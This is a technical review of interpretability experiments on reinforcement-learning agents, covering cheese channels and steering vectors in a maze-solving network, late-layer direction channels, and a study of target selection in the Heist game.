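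Resampling with the cheese in the same place also suggests that the channels don't hold the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. The donor and recipient mazes had different walls, which help determine that choice, so the mouse would probably have chosen differently in some of the donor mazes. If the channels held the choice, the patch should have carried it over to the recipient. The most probable action changed in only 11% of cases, and some of those changes may have had other causes.

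Each activation in these channels depends on only a small part of the maze, which makes it even less likely that the channels determine whether the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner. Lengthening the path to the cheese can make the mouse head for the corner instead. If the changed walls are far from the cheese, the activations that mark the cheese stay exactly the same, so something else in the network must cause the change in destination.

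These channels meet the working definition's requirement that a goal representation influence behaviour across layouts, but they track the cheese even when the mouse is heading for the corner. They supply a possible target, and other parts of the network determine whether the mouse goes to it. Further training could therefore make the mouse ignore cheese altogether while leaving all eleven channels intact, and a researcher who examined only those channels to explain the new behaviour would find no change.

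## Steering the maze agent with the cheese vector and the top-right vector

Before Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels, they used a cruder method to make the mouse ignore the cheese, subtracting one fixed pattern, the cheese vector, from all the activations in a layer. Turner, who supervised the project, later found another pattern, the top-right vector, which draws the mouse to the top right corner. Each vector comes from a pair of runs that differ only in the picture of the maze, and most of the results are what one would expect if the network represented a different maze, though Turner presents both vectors as edits to the network's goals.

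### Building the two vectors

Let $h(m,c,p)$ be the activations of the layer that contains the cheese channels, for a maze with walls $m$, cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$. Writing $\varnothing$ for $c$ means that there is no cheese, and $s$ is the mouse's starting square. In this notation, the cheese vector introduced earlier is

$$v_{\text{cheese}}=h(m,c,s)-h(m,\varnothing,s)$$

Mini and colleagues computed the cheese vector once for each maze and added $\alpha\,v_{\text{cheese}}$ to the layer's activations at every step, regardless of the mouse's position. They tried tuning $\alpha$, but adding or subtracting the unscaled vector ($\alpha = \pm 1$) worked best. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size to the same activations. This made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the vector has a more specific effect than just disturbing the layer.

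The top-right vector began with an observation by Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers. In many mazes, walls fill the actual corner of the grid, and the mouse can only get somewhere near it. Grietzer noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when the last reachable square lies closer to that corner. Turner therefore took a maze and made a copy with an open path to the corner. He left the mouse at the starting square and the cheese in the same place in both. If $m'$ stands for the walls of the copy, the vector is

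$$v_{\text{top-right}}=h(m',c,s)-h(m,c,s)$$

Mini and colleagues give two incompatible definitions of this vector. The definition above follows an appendix to their paper. The formula in the main text subtracts the activations for the opened maze from those for the original, and also removes the cheese from the opened maze. Turner's post doesn't give the order of subtraction, but the cheese stays in place in both of its mazes, which contradicts the main text. The results also make sense only with the appendix's order, because adding the main text's version would amount to closing the path and strengthening the signal from the cheese, which should not send the mouse to the corner.

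### Results in a hundred mazes

Mini and colleagues tested both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding the cheese vector had no effect on that probability. Adding the top-right vector raised the probability of stepping towards the top-right corner, but subtracting the vector did not lower that probability.

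Turner then repeated the cheese vector subtraction on Langosco and colleagues' other fourteen maze networks. He had predicted with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven, and it worked on nearly all fourteen. The exceptions were the networks with the smallest regions, which rarely or never go out of their way for cheese. The network with a 14-by-14 region weakly avoided the cheese after the subtraction, and Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might work better there. In the network with a six-by-six region, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze, so addition does not always fail.

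The top-right vector works over a wide range of strengths. In maze 0 (numbered by the random seed that generates it), without the vector, the mouse ends up in a dead end below the top-right corner. Adding half the vector has a minor effect, but adding all of it draws the mouse strongly to the corner. Turner found that adding five times the vector changed little more, and that ten times still gave roughly reasonable behaviour. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left everywhere.

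### Why each vector works in only one direction

The mouse's starting square, in the maze that supplied the vector, is the easiest place to see what each edit does. There the arithmetic is exact:

| Edit at the starting square | Resulting activations | Picture that would produce them | Effect at decision squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | $h(m,\varnothing,s)$ | The maze without cheese | Much less cheese-seeking |
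| Add the cheese vector | $2h(m,c,s)-h(m,\varnothing,s)$ | None in general | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | $h(m',c,s)$ | The maze with an open path to the corner | More corner-seeking |
| Subtract the top-right vector | $2h(m,c,s)-h(m',c,s)$ | None in general | No change |

The two edits that work give the later layers exactly the same activations that a changed picture would. The other two edits fail, and they push the activations beyond those of any picture the researchers used, away from the other picture in the pair.

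That does not explain why the mouse's behaviour stays the same in the failed cases rather than changing in some unforeseen way. For the cheese vector, Grietzer proposed that subtracting it signals to the later layers that there is no cheese at a certain place, while adding it signals that there is definitely cheese there, which they already register. Mini and colleagues had initially hypothesised that the vector carried a general motivation to get cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese. In the typical maze, the mouse already steps towards the cheese with high probability, which leaves little room for an increase, but it ignores the cheese in enough mazes that a general increase should have been visible.

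A commenter on Turner's post offered a similar explanation for the top-right vector, suggesting that adding it makes the network register a path that does not exist. On this explanation, subtracting the vector has no effect because the network registers no such path to begin with.

The network's structure may help explain why subtracting the top-right vector has little effect. The next block of layers starts with a rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose an activation is 0 when the corner is closed and 0.6 when it is open. With the corner closed, adding the vector produces 0.6, while subtracting it produces −0.6, which the rectifier turns back into 0. Mini and colleagues point out that negative values can also bypass the block and reach later layers directly, so this can only be part of the explanation. The rectifier also doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector has little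 effect. If cheese raises an activation from 0 to 0.6, adding the vector when cheese is present produces 1.2, which a rectifier leaves unchanged. The later layers would have to respond to 1.2 much as they respond to 0.6.

### Subtracting the cheese vector compared with hiding the cheese

To the objection that the subtraction trivially deletes the cheese, Turner answers that this is exact only at the starting square. A short calculation gives the size of the discrepancy elsewhere. Let $\Delta(p)=h(m,c,p)-h(m,\varnothing,p)$ be the cheese's contribution to the activations when the mouse is at $p$. Then

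$$h(m,c,p)-v_{\text{cheese}}=h(m,\varnothing,p)+\big[\Delta(p)-\Delta(s)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the activations for the maze without cheese. The bracketed term is the error, which is zero unless the cheese's contribution to the activations depends on where the mouse is.

In this layer, subtracting the cheese vector can differ from deleting the cheese only at activations whose window of the picture includes both the cheese and the mouse, either at its present square or at the start. The windows reach about eight squares each way, so the two edits are exactly equivalent if the cheese is more than about sixteen squares from both the mouse and the start, horizontally or vertically. At shorter distances, they differ in only part of the layer. Turner's answer is therefore correct in general, but at many squares in large mazes the edit is trivial, or nearly so, in the objection's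 sense.

Mini and colleagues also computed the mouse's action probabilities at every square of a maze, first without cheese and then with the cheese present and the cheese vector subtracted. The two sets of probabilities were practically identical in mazes 0 and 12 but differed in maze 7. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what subtracting the vector does.

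Maze 7 is only five squares by five, so the mouse and the cheese are always close enough to influence many of the same activations. The arithmetic can be wrong when they do, and this may fully explain why the match failed in maze 7, but a few mazes are not enough to tell. Making the same comparison in all 100 mazes would show how often the match fails and whether it fails mainly in small ones.

The way the vector transfers between mazes is stronger evidence that it erases the signal from cheese at a particular place, rather than reducing the mouse's motivation to get cheese. A vector computed in maze 0 makes the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese at the same position in the picture. The same vector does nothing in maze 3. Mini and colleagues report that transfer works only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A vector that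 reduced motivation should work wherever the cheese is.

The two-square tolerance also fits this reading. The layer's 16-by-16 grid covers a 25-by-25 maze, so moving the cheese two squares shifts its mark by little more than one grid position. The mark spreads over several positions, so the vector still overlaps most of it.

### Does the top-right vector change the maze or the mouse's priorities?

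It is less clear what the top-right vector does. A commenter on Turner's post argued that it modifies the network's perception of the world and leaves its values alone. Suppose training has produced an agent that values going up and to the right and also values cheese. The commenter sketched its preferences with a formula, which he or she described as probably very oversimplified:

$$U=x+y+10\cdot[\text{found cheese}]$$

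Here $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates of the square where the mouse ends up. As an invented example, suppose the highest-scoring square without cheese that the mouse can reach is at $x=20$, $y=14$, for a score of 34. The cheese is at $x=12$, $y=14$ and scores 36 with the bonus, so the mouse goes to the cheese. Now suppose the vector makes the network represent an open path to the corner at $x=24$, $y=24$. The corner scores 48, so the mouse heads there, although the formula has not changed.

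Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right and that adding the vector raises this priority. Turner takes a similar view in a footnote to his post. He thinks it is reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, though he could imagine changing his mind. By "want" he means only an influence on the policy to steer towards something in some contexts. This definition is so broad that a mouse that heads for the corner because it misperceives the walls also wants the corner more. The definition therefore does not settle the factual question of whether the edited network registers a path that does not exist.

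Turner had been puzzled that the vector transfers between mazes, because he had expected a motivation to go to the corner to be entangled with information about where the walls are. Another commenter suggested that the vector may help determine which circuits the network uses, or how much weight competing circuits get, without taking part in calculating any route. Such a signal would not need to contain information about the walls, so it could work in any maze.

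Turner's transfer experiments gave mixed results:

- With the vector from maze 0, the mouse in maze 2 went to the corner.
- In maze 28, the same vector produced a tendency to go up and then right, and the mouse did not quite reach the corner.
- With a vector from maze 1, which is only three squares by three, the mouse in the much larger maze 60 navigated competently to the middle.

The mouse's trip to the middle of maze 60 makes more sense if the vector marks a place in the picture. Small mazes sit in the middle of the grid, surrounded by wall, so a square opened at the corner of maze 1 lies close to the centre of the picture, which is roughly where the mouse in maze 60 went. The trip is hard to explain if the vector only gives more weight to corner-seeking, because the mouse should then have gone to the corner of maze 60.

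The same conclusion is supported by the fact that each activation in this layer depends on only a limited window of the maze. Opening a path can change only the activations within about eight squares of the altered walls, so the top-right vector is zero everywhere else. It therefore can't be a general change of priorities applied across the whole layer. It could still be a local signal that makes the area near the opened path more attractive without describing its walls, which would be closer to a target than to a perception.

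### Combining the vectors

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner, so each edit had the same effect as it did alone. They were surprised that the vectors did not interfere, but they claim only that this is sometimes true.

The cheese vector is zero except near the cheese, and the top-right vector is zero except near the opened path, so when the cheese is far from the corner they alter different activations. Deleting the cheese and opening a path likewise alter different parts of the picture. Both vectors also make the same choice more likely at a decision square, since a mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads for the top right. Getting both effects at once is therefore less surprising, and is a fairly easy test of whether vectors combine.

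A commenter on Turner's post stated the claim more precisely. Let $D(a,b)$ be the change in the output of the later layers when the researcher adds $a$ times the cheese vector and $b$ times the top-right vector. If the effects simply add up, then

$$D(a,b)=D(a,0)+D(0,b)$$

The results so far suggest that this roughly holds when $a$ is negative, $b$ is positive and neither is too large. The commenter was surprised that the effects seemed to stop so abruptly at zero, and proposed measuring it over a wider range. Plotting $D$ against each coefficient would show whether the effects stop there or the response only flattens.

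### Tests that would separate the readings

The existing experiments mostly start from mazes in which the cheese is visible and the path to the corner is closed. Starting from the opposite conditions would be informative. If the top-right vector makes the network represent the path to the corner as open, adding it should have little effect in a maze where that path is already open. If the vector instead raises the priority of the corner, adding it should make the mouse more attracted to the corner even there. Subtracting the vector in the open maze would be less useful, because at the starting square this restores the closed maze's activations, so corner-seeking must fall to its closed-maze level under either interpretation.

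A better test would look for other behaviour that depends on seeing the path. Adding the top-right vector doesn't remove the wall that blocks the way to the corner. If the vector makes the network register a gap in that wall, the mouse should keep trying to walk through it. If the vector instead gives the corner a higher priority and the network still registers the walls correctly, the mouse should stop at the nearest reachable square or look for another way round. The unedited mouse may also push against walls now and then, so the researcher should record its moves at the same square for comparison, both in the closed maze and in a maze with a real opening.

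The network's second output could serve the same purpose for the cheese vector. This output estimates future reward, and the training algorithm used it alongside the action probabilities. If subtracting the vector hides the cheese, the estimate at every square should match the one for the same maze without cheese. If the estimate still varies with the distance to the cheese while the mouse walks past, the network still detects the cheese, and the vector must be acting on the choice of where to go. The test would be weaker if the unedited network's estimate hardly responded to cheese in unfamiliar places, so the researcher would have to check that first.

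Commenters also proposed repeating the edits at other layers. One, on the original write-up by Mini and colleagues, noted that subtracting the cheese vector from the pixels removes the cheese from the picture. The subtraction should keep working in layers that mainly decode the picture, and the layer where it fails would mark where the network starts to plan its moves. A commenter on Turner's post made a related suggestion about the top-right vector. If a later layer represents an attraction to the corner, which the network computes from the path, then subtracting the vector there should reduce corner-seeking even when no path is open, and the asymmetry would weaken or disappear.

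Turner replied that he had chosen the layer by trying the cheese vector at all of them. He recalled that only this one gave interesting results, though he had not checked recently. His recollection is hard to reconcile with what the earliest layers compute. Each activation in the first convolutional layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, so the cheese affects the activations in the same way wherever the mouse is, unless the two are almost touching. Subtracting the vector there should therefore be equivalent to removing the cheese for nearly every mouse position, and the mouse should act as if the cheese were absent. A failure at that layer would suggest a fault in the procedure, whereas failures at later layers would be more interesting, because the cheese's effect on those activations may depend on the mouse's position and on the route between them.

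## Direction signals in the last layers of the maze network

The cheese channels, about halfway through the network, mark a place in the maze, and later layers have to convert that location into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 follow-up study of the same network, found channels near the end of the network that act as signals for directions, such as "go up" and "go right". Switching one of them off changes where the mouse ends up, but these channels are so close to the output that the change is weak evidence about the mouse's goal.

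### Finding a channel for "up"

The study began with two mazes that differ in a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in the first maze and right in the second. The study looked for activations that differ between the mazes, since identical ones cannot distinguish the two routes. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. Only two fully connected layers, which combine numbers from the whole picture, come between this layer and the action probabilities.

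The author then rotated both mazes to make eight in all and added up the channel's activations in each. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the route to the cheese starts upwards, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

Adding up the activations discards their positions, but the author had already checked these and found only that high values occur around the mouse. In the cheese channels, the high values follow the cheese instead. Channel 121 therefore seems to hold information about the mouse's next step, and nothing in its pattern indicates a destination.

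Nine more channels in the layer also responded to direction:

| Direction | Channels in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| Up | 121, 71 |
| Right | 73 |
| Left | 112, 80 |
| Down | 123, 17 |
| Two directions | 21 (down or left), 35 (up or left), 7 (up or right) |

The author checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other labels are tentative. Channel 7 here is unrelated to the cheese channel 7, which is in an earlier layer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also describes channels that represent directions, in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

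### Where "up" leads when the cheese moves

The author next collected 1,000 large mazes with the cheese in its training area and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, the mouse stood on the decision square, and the activations in channel 121 summed to more than 30.

| | Cheese in the training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Up leads to the cheese, and the mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
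| Up leads to the cheese, but the mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Up leads to the corner, and the mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Up leads to the corner, but the mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up in over 95% of mazes in both columns, so the final layers respond to the channel in much the same way wherever the cheese is. Going up nearly always leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the training area, but leads to the corner in 61% of mazes when the cheese is elsewhere. The results for channel 73 and "right" are almost the same. When channel 73 is high and the cheese is outside the training area, the mouse goes right in 98% of mazes, and in about two thirds of those it is heading for the corner. So whatever makes the mouse choose the corner mostly happens before the last two layers.

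The difference between the columns is probably exaggerated. The author points out that decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training area, and the comparison doesn't control for this. The percentages also cover only mazes in which the channel was high, so they don't estimate how often the mouse finds cheese in general.

When the cheese was outside the training area and channel 121 was high, the mouse went a way other than up in 11% of the mazes where up led to the cheese, but in under 1% of those where up led to the corner. Other channels must sometimes outweigh this one, mainly when up leads to the cheese. That fits the author's hypothesis that many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the last layers add up the pushes. The author guesses that the mouse first learned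 to go to the corner and then started to learn to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the old tendency had disappeared.

A footnote in the study is also evidence against the simplest shortcut, that channel 121 responds whenever the square above is free. In these mazes, whenever the channel was high, up led to either the cheese or the corner. But a decision square normally has at least one exit that leads to neither, the way back to the start, and in a winding maze that exit will sometimes be the upper one. A channel that responded to any free square above should have been high in some of those mazes. Because the network has no memory, the information about where the upper exit leads must come from the layout. The strength of this evidence depends on how many decision squares had an upper exit that led to neither the cheese nor the corner, which the study does not report.

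### Switching off "up"

The author tested whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up by setting the channel to zero throughout whole runs. Zero is a reasonable value because the channel is often close to zero. The test used 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up to get there from its starting corner, so the author predicted that it would find the cheese more often without the channel.

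The edited mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, compared with 40% before the edit. In 15.7% of mazes, only the edited mouse found it, and in 3.5% only the original did. That is 157 mazes gained and 35 lost, a difference far too large to be chance. The four published outcomes add up to only 98%, but the missing 2% could not reverse the result.

The simpler explanation for the success rates is that the edit weakened a push upwards in mazes where going up is usually a mistake. The success rates alone could also suggest that the edit made the mouse keener on cheese. Placing cheese in the top left corner would help distinguish these explanations, because a keener mouse should find it more often there too, while a mouse with a weaker upward push should find it less often. The study did not include this test, nor did it zero other channels for comparison.

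The author also zeroed sixteen channels at once, chosen because they seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. The action probabilities changed greatly, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Information about direction is evidently spread over many channels. The author considers zeroing a poor test, because some of these channels never come near zero in normal operation. For example, the sum for channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55.

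All these interventions removed signals. The study did not raise channel 121 to drive the mouse upwards, or copy its values from one maze to another.

### Walls, corners and the pull to the top right

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They visualised what its layers compute and redrew mazes to see how the action probabilities changed, but they did not edit any activations.

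In the first convolutional layer, individual channels respond to walls, paths and corners, but none obviously responds to the mouse or the cheese. When Trim and Grayston grouped positions by their values across all 64 channels, however, they found groups for the mouse and the cheese. Searching channels one by one can therefore miss information that the network holds. In another early layer, the pattern around the mouse seemed to spread along the corridors, with one version for "right" and another for "up". Trim and Grayston speculate that the network is starting to trace routes there, but they call the patterns fuzzy and did not test the idea.

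The redrawn mazes give more evidence about the pull to the corner. In a maze without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of over 80%, which could be a habit of going up or an attempt to reach the corner. In the next maze, the mouse could go up, or go left and get closer to its goal, which in context seems to mean the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%. A fixed habit of going up cannot explain that, although one maze is limited evidence.

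Trim and Grayston also considered whether the mouse might go to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. They placed the mouse there with the cheese to the left. The probability of moving down was about 51%, and the probability of moving left was less than 10%.

A saliency map shows what a network is responding to by highlighting the parts of a picture that contribute most to the output. With the cheese at the bottom left, the maze network's map strongly highlighted the top right of the maze and only faintly highlighted the cheese. This suggests that the top right matters to the decision, but the map doesn't show how the network uses it. The network could be treating the area as a destination or checking its walls.

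### What an edit near the output can show

Let $c$ be the eleven cheese channels and $w$ the other 117 channels in the same layer, which include what the network has registered about the walls. Let $d$ be the activations of the last convolutional layer. Everything in $d$ is computed from $c$ and $w$, and the action probabilities are computed from $d$:

$$d=g(c,w),\qquad \pi=f(d)$$

The function $g$ covers the last seven convolutional layers. If the mouse has a destination and works out a route to it, much of the route-finding probably happens in $g$. If the mouse relies on a heuristic instead, $g$ implements a simpler rule, such as producing "up" wherever a long enough corridor leads upwards.

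Zeroing channel 121 overwrites part of $d$ after $g$ has finished, so the experiment tests only $f$. It shows that the channel pushes the final layers' output towards moving up, which would be true whether $g$ had computed a route to the corner or applied a habit. Similarly, if a mouse changes its behaviour after further training and the direction channels turn out to carry the change, the cause could be either a new target or a new habit earlier in the network.

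A researcher can often send the mouse to a particular square with one fixed edit to the cheese channels, because the network finds the route. To do the same with the direction channels, the researcher would have to work out the route and change the edit at every turn. Leaving "up" switched on would drive the mouse into the first dead end above it.

An edit in the earliest layers mostly changes what the network detects in the scene. A target, if there is one, is more likely to show up between those layers and the last ones. For example, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that in an agent that collects keys and a gem in the game Heist, the identity of the current target is easiest to read in the convolutional layers, and the direction of movement in a later layer. The right depth for an edit has to be found separately for each network.

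### Connecting the cheese channels to the direction channels

Mini and colleagues edited the cheese channels and recorded only the mouse's actions. The follow-up study edited a direction channel and left the cheese channels alone. An experiment combining the two would edit the cheese channels and measure whether the unedited direction channels change to suit each maze layout.

The single-wall pair of mazes is a good model for it:

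1. Draw two mazes with the mouse at the same junction and the same place chosen for the cheese. The route to that place starts upwards in one maze and to the right in the other. In both, the route to the corner starts to the left.
2. Keep the walls within about eight squares of the chosen place identical, because the cheese channels also respond to nearby walls.
3. Leave the cheese out of both mazes and record channels 121 and 73 as a baseline.
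4. Record the eleven cheese channels in a third maze that has cheese at the chosen place and the same walls around it. Copy these values into both mazes.
5. Record channels 121 and 73 again, along with the action probabilities.
6. Repeat with many pairs, and with real cheese at the chosen place for comparison.

The edit is the same in both mazes, so if the direction channels respond differently, the difference must come from the walls.

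| What the later layers do with the edit | Route starts upwards | Route starts to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a route to the marked place | Channel 121 rises | Channel 73 rises |
| Turn the mark into a fixed move | One channel rises | The same channel rises |
| Use other channels to choose the move | Neither rises, but the mouse goes up | Neither rises, but the mouse goes right |

The first outcome is the most likely for places near the top right, given the earlier retargeting results. The direction channels may not respond at all for places where the mouse ignores real cheese, so the comparison with real cheese is essential.

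A further run could repeat the edit while holding the direction channels at their baseline values. If the mouse then stopped turning towards the marked place, the cheese channels must affect its movement through the direction channels. Holding just the ten known channels would probably block only part of the effect, because zeroing sixteen channels had little effect on where the mouse ended up.

The corner is harder to test because nobody has identified channels that mark it. The closest substitute is the top-right vector, which a researcher could add halfway through the network in mazes where the way to the corner starts to the left or downwards. If the direction channels then switched to "left" or "down" as the layout required, the mouse would be following a route to the corner. If they kept signalling "up" and "right" even where those led to dead ends, a habit of moving up and right would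 be enough to explain why the mouse goes to the corner.

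## An agent with several targets: the Heist game

In the maze experiments, the cheese competed with the top right corner. A researcher can remove the cheese from the picture but not the corner, which is only a place. Heist, another Procgen game, has up to four targets, all of them visible objects. The Heist study whose probes came up in the previous section, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extended the maze work to this game. Some of its edits sent the agent to a different object, in some cases nearly every time. But the agent had learned to visit the objects in a fixed order, so it is hard to tell whether an edit gave it a new target or made it overlook an old one.

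### Keys, locks and a gem

The player in Heist has to steal a gem from a maze. Locks in three colours block the way, and each opens with a key of the same colour found elsewhere in the maze (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the player holds. According to *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on using language models to design training levels, the player must open the locks in order and scores only for taking the gem. In a full level, the agent therefore collects the blue key, the green key, the red key and finally the gem. Simpler levels have fewer keys or none. The colours of the walls and background also vary between levels (*Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, 2023), so an agent can't rely on a fixed backdrop to pick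 out the objects.

The display of held keys matters because these agents usually have no memory. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard games to need little or none, and their baseline agents receive only the current picture as input. The thesis used a reduced version of the network design from *Understanding RL Vision*, where an agent playing CoinRun also chose each action from the current picture alone. Such a network keeps no record of having collected the blue key. That information has to come from the current picture, for example from the absence of a blue key in the maze or its presence in the corner display.

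### What several targets add to the test

A maze mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads for the top right, whatever the edit changed. In Heist, an agent that abandons the blue key has three other objects to choose from, so its choice can reveal more about the edit. If the edit strengthens the pull of the red key, the agent should go to the red key while the blue and green keys are still in view. If the edit hides only the blue key, the agent should go wherever it goes when there is no blue key.

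The test works only if the two predictions differ. In Heist, an agent that sees no blue key goes to the green one, because that is next in the order. Redirecting the agent from blue to green is therefore the least informative result, and also the one the author achieved most reliably.

### A question about choice becomes a question about order

The author trained a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. The maze network had fifteen convolutional layers. Training ran for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels, because the small network did not learn the game from a few hundred. By the end, the network's average reward was 9.99 out of a possible 10. Most of the results come from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

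The author originally wanted to know how the agent chooses between targets, and in particular whether it picks the most efficient one. He or she built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem in different arms. Only the gem earns a reward, so the efficient choice is to go straight to it. The agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials.

After that, little remained to explain about the agent's choice of object. The study next examined how the network represents which object is next and how it switches to the following one.

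### Shared channels for all four objects

Mini and colleagues had found channels that track the cheese, so Heist agents might have separate channels for each object. To test this, the author recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze with one object at the end, made four versions of the picture at every step, each with a different object in the same place, and compared each channel's average activation between versions.

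The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent walked, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. The author concludes that the network encodes the target's identity in how strongly these shared channels are active.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. The four pictures have the same walls and agent position, which affect the averages at every step regardless of the object, so the averages should move together even if the network handled each object quite differently. The constant gap between the averages does show that the network's activations depend on which object is there. But each maze had only one object, so the object in view was always the one the agent was heading for.

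The author's probes for the current target were right 99.3% of the time in conv3a and 76.8% in the second fully connected layer. The probes for direction did best in that second layer, at 67.3%. Because the order is fixed, the current target is always the first remaining object in the list of blue, green, red and gem. A probe can therefore identify the target from which objects remain, even if the network never represents a target.

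Two of the probe results also look more like failures of the probes than facts about the network. The probe on the whole of the first layer, conv1a, reached only 20% accuracy, although the author found single channels in that layer that detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. In the last fully connected layer, the probes predicted neither the target nor the direction better than chance. The author attributes this to compression into the final outputs, but if that layer produces the action probabilities, it must contain the direction of the next move.

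The channels might appear to be shared only because each one mixes several features that a better method would separate. To test this, the author trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. The agent performed almost as well when the autoencoders' output replaced the original activations, but the features were no more specific to one object than the channels were. This makes hidden object-specific features less likely, at least in the two layers tested.

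### Redirecting the agent by adding one number

If the level of activation encodes the target, raising or lowering it should change the target. The author tried the simplest intervention, adding the same number to every activation in a layer, and tested a range of numbers in the cross maze. Other steering methods, including vectors that push the agent towards or away from an object, like those used on the maze mouse, gave much less precise control.

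The table lists the strongest results and the change to the picture that would be expected to have the same effect on an agent that simply follows the usual order.

| Layer and number added | First object collected | Comparable change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blue key, 93% | None |
| conv4a, +4.8 | Green key, 94% | Remove the blue key |
| conv4a, −5.8 | Red key, 52% | Remove the blue and green keys |
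| conv2a, +0.30 | Red key, 75% | Remove the blue and green keys |
| conv1a, best value | Gem, 50% | Remove all three keys |

The agent still navigated, although it more often collected nothing at extreme values. The author admits that it is hard to predict which value will lead to which object. The percentages are also the highest found in a search over many values, which tends to inflate them. The usual remedy is to test the chosen values again in new trials.

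Adding the same number everywhere gives no information about where the green key is, so if the edited agent finds that key wherever it lies, the network must be supplying the location itself. The experiment may not have shown this, because the author varied the objects' positions within each arm but describes moving objects between arms only for a later test. If every object kept its own arm, an edit that made the agent prefer, say, the upper arm would look the same as one that made it prefer the green key. Repeating the offsets with the objects shuffled between arms would distinguish the two.

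If the agent does follow the key, the author's explanation is that the edit imitates a later stage of the game. Over a full level, the average activation of one channel in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected objects, so adding 4.8 could resemble having collected one or two of them. On this account, the edit would change the agent's perception, because the network would represent the blue key as already collected and the agent would go on to the green one.

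But the explanation fits only some of the results in the table. Larger positive numbers in conv4a should make the activations resemble those of still later stages, sending the agent to the red key and then the gem, yet the best rate for the gem in that layer was 3%. Steering the agent to the red key required a negative number, which pushes the activations below their level at the start of a game, unlike any normal stage. The author suggests a kind of wraparound effect but leaves the question open. For conv1a, the author thinks an edit so early in the network may bypass the learned preference for the blue key. The edit may equally have distorted the picture enough for the network to miss the keys, leaving the gem as the obvious target, as in a level without keys.

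### Blanking out parts of the maze

Activation rises over a game because of changes at particular locations. Activations are strongly negative along the corridors that the agent still has to visit, and when the agent collects an object, the activations around that spot jump to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

To test it, the author held the activations in three of the cross maze's four arms at zero. The walls were unchanged, but the agent abandoned the blue key and went to the green key in the remaining arm. This kind of redirection worked in 100% of trials. The author then shuffled the objects between the arms, and the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to redirect the agent every time, but leaving out one of the 13 cut the success rate by up to 25%.

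The blanking experiment provides the best causal evidence in the study, partly because zero is a normal value for these activations. In another test, the author redirected the agent by changing one channel at a single position, but most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The author therefore gives the blanking experiment more weight.

The author describes the negative activations in two ways that are not quite consistent, first as suppressing future objectives until their turn comes and then as marking areas worth visiting. If they suppressed objectives, setting them to zero should have lifted the suppression and drawn the agent to the objects in the blanked arms. The agent kept away from those arms, so the experiment supports the second description.

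The result also doesn't show that the agent acquired a new target. With the activations for three arms set to zero, it went to the only arm left. Activations in an area are also close to zero after the agent has collected the object there, so the edit probably makes the network treat those arms as finished or empty. It may also make the network treat the corridors there as closed, since the same activations depend on the layout of the maze. Removing the three objects from the picture, and separately walling off the three arms, would show whether either change has the same effect as the edit.

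### What the fixed order hides

In every training level with a blue key, going for that key first was right. The network could therefore succeed without learning how far away the green key was or comparing the two keys. It only had to go to the blue key if there was one, otherwise the green key, otherwise the red key, otherwise the gem. An agent following these rules would seem to carry out a four-stage plan, although it would only be responding to which objects are present.

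An agent following a plan or a list doesn't need to compare targets. The interventions can't distinguish a plan from a list, because making the network treat the blue key as absent moves it to the next item in either case. The 93% preference in the cross maze does rule out a sensible comparison by reward, which would have sent the agent to the gem. The remaining 7% could still be evidence of some comparison if the agent tended to skip the blue key when it lay deep in its arm and another object was close. The author could check this without any new intervention.

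The blanking experiment rules out only the simplest kind of action-selection shortcut, a constant habit such as "go up", because the edited agent avoids whichever arms the researcher blanks out. More elaborate shortcuts remain possible. Each arm of a cross maze corresponds to one first move, so an agent that finds nothing worth visiting on the left behaves the same as one with a rule against going left. A researcher could tell these apart in a winding maze, where the path to an object on the left may start upwards. A perception change remains the best explanation for most of the results, but the study doesn't rule out a changed goal.

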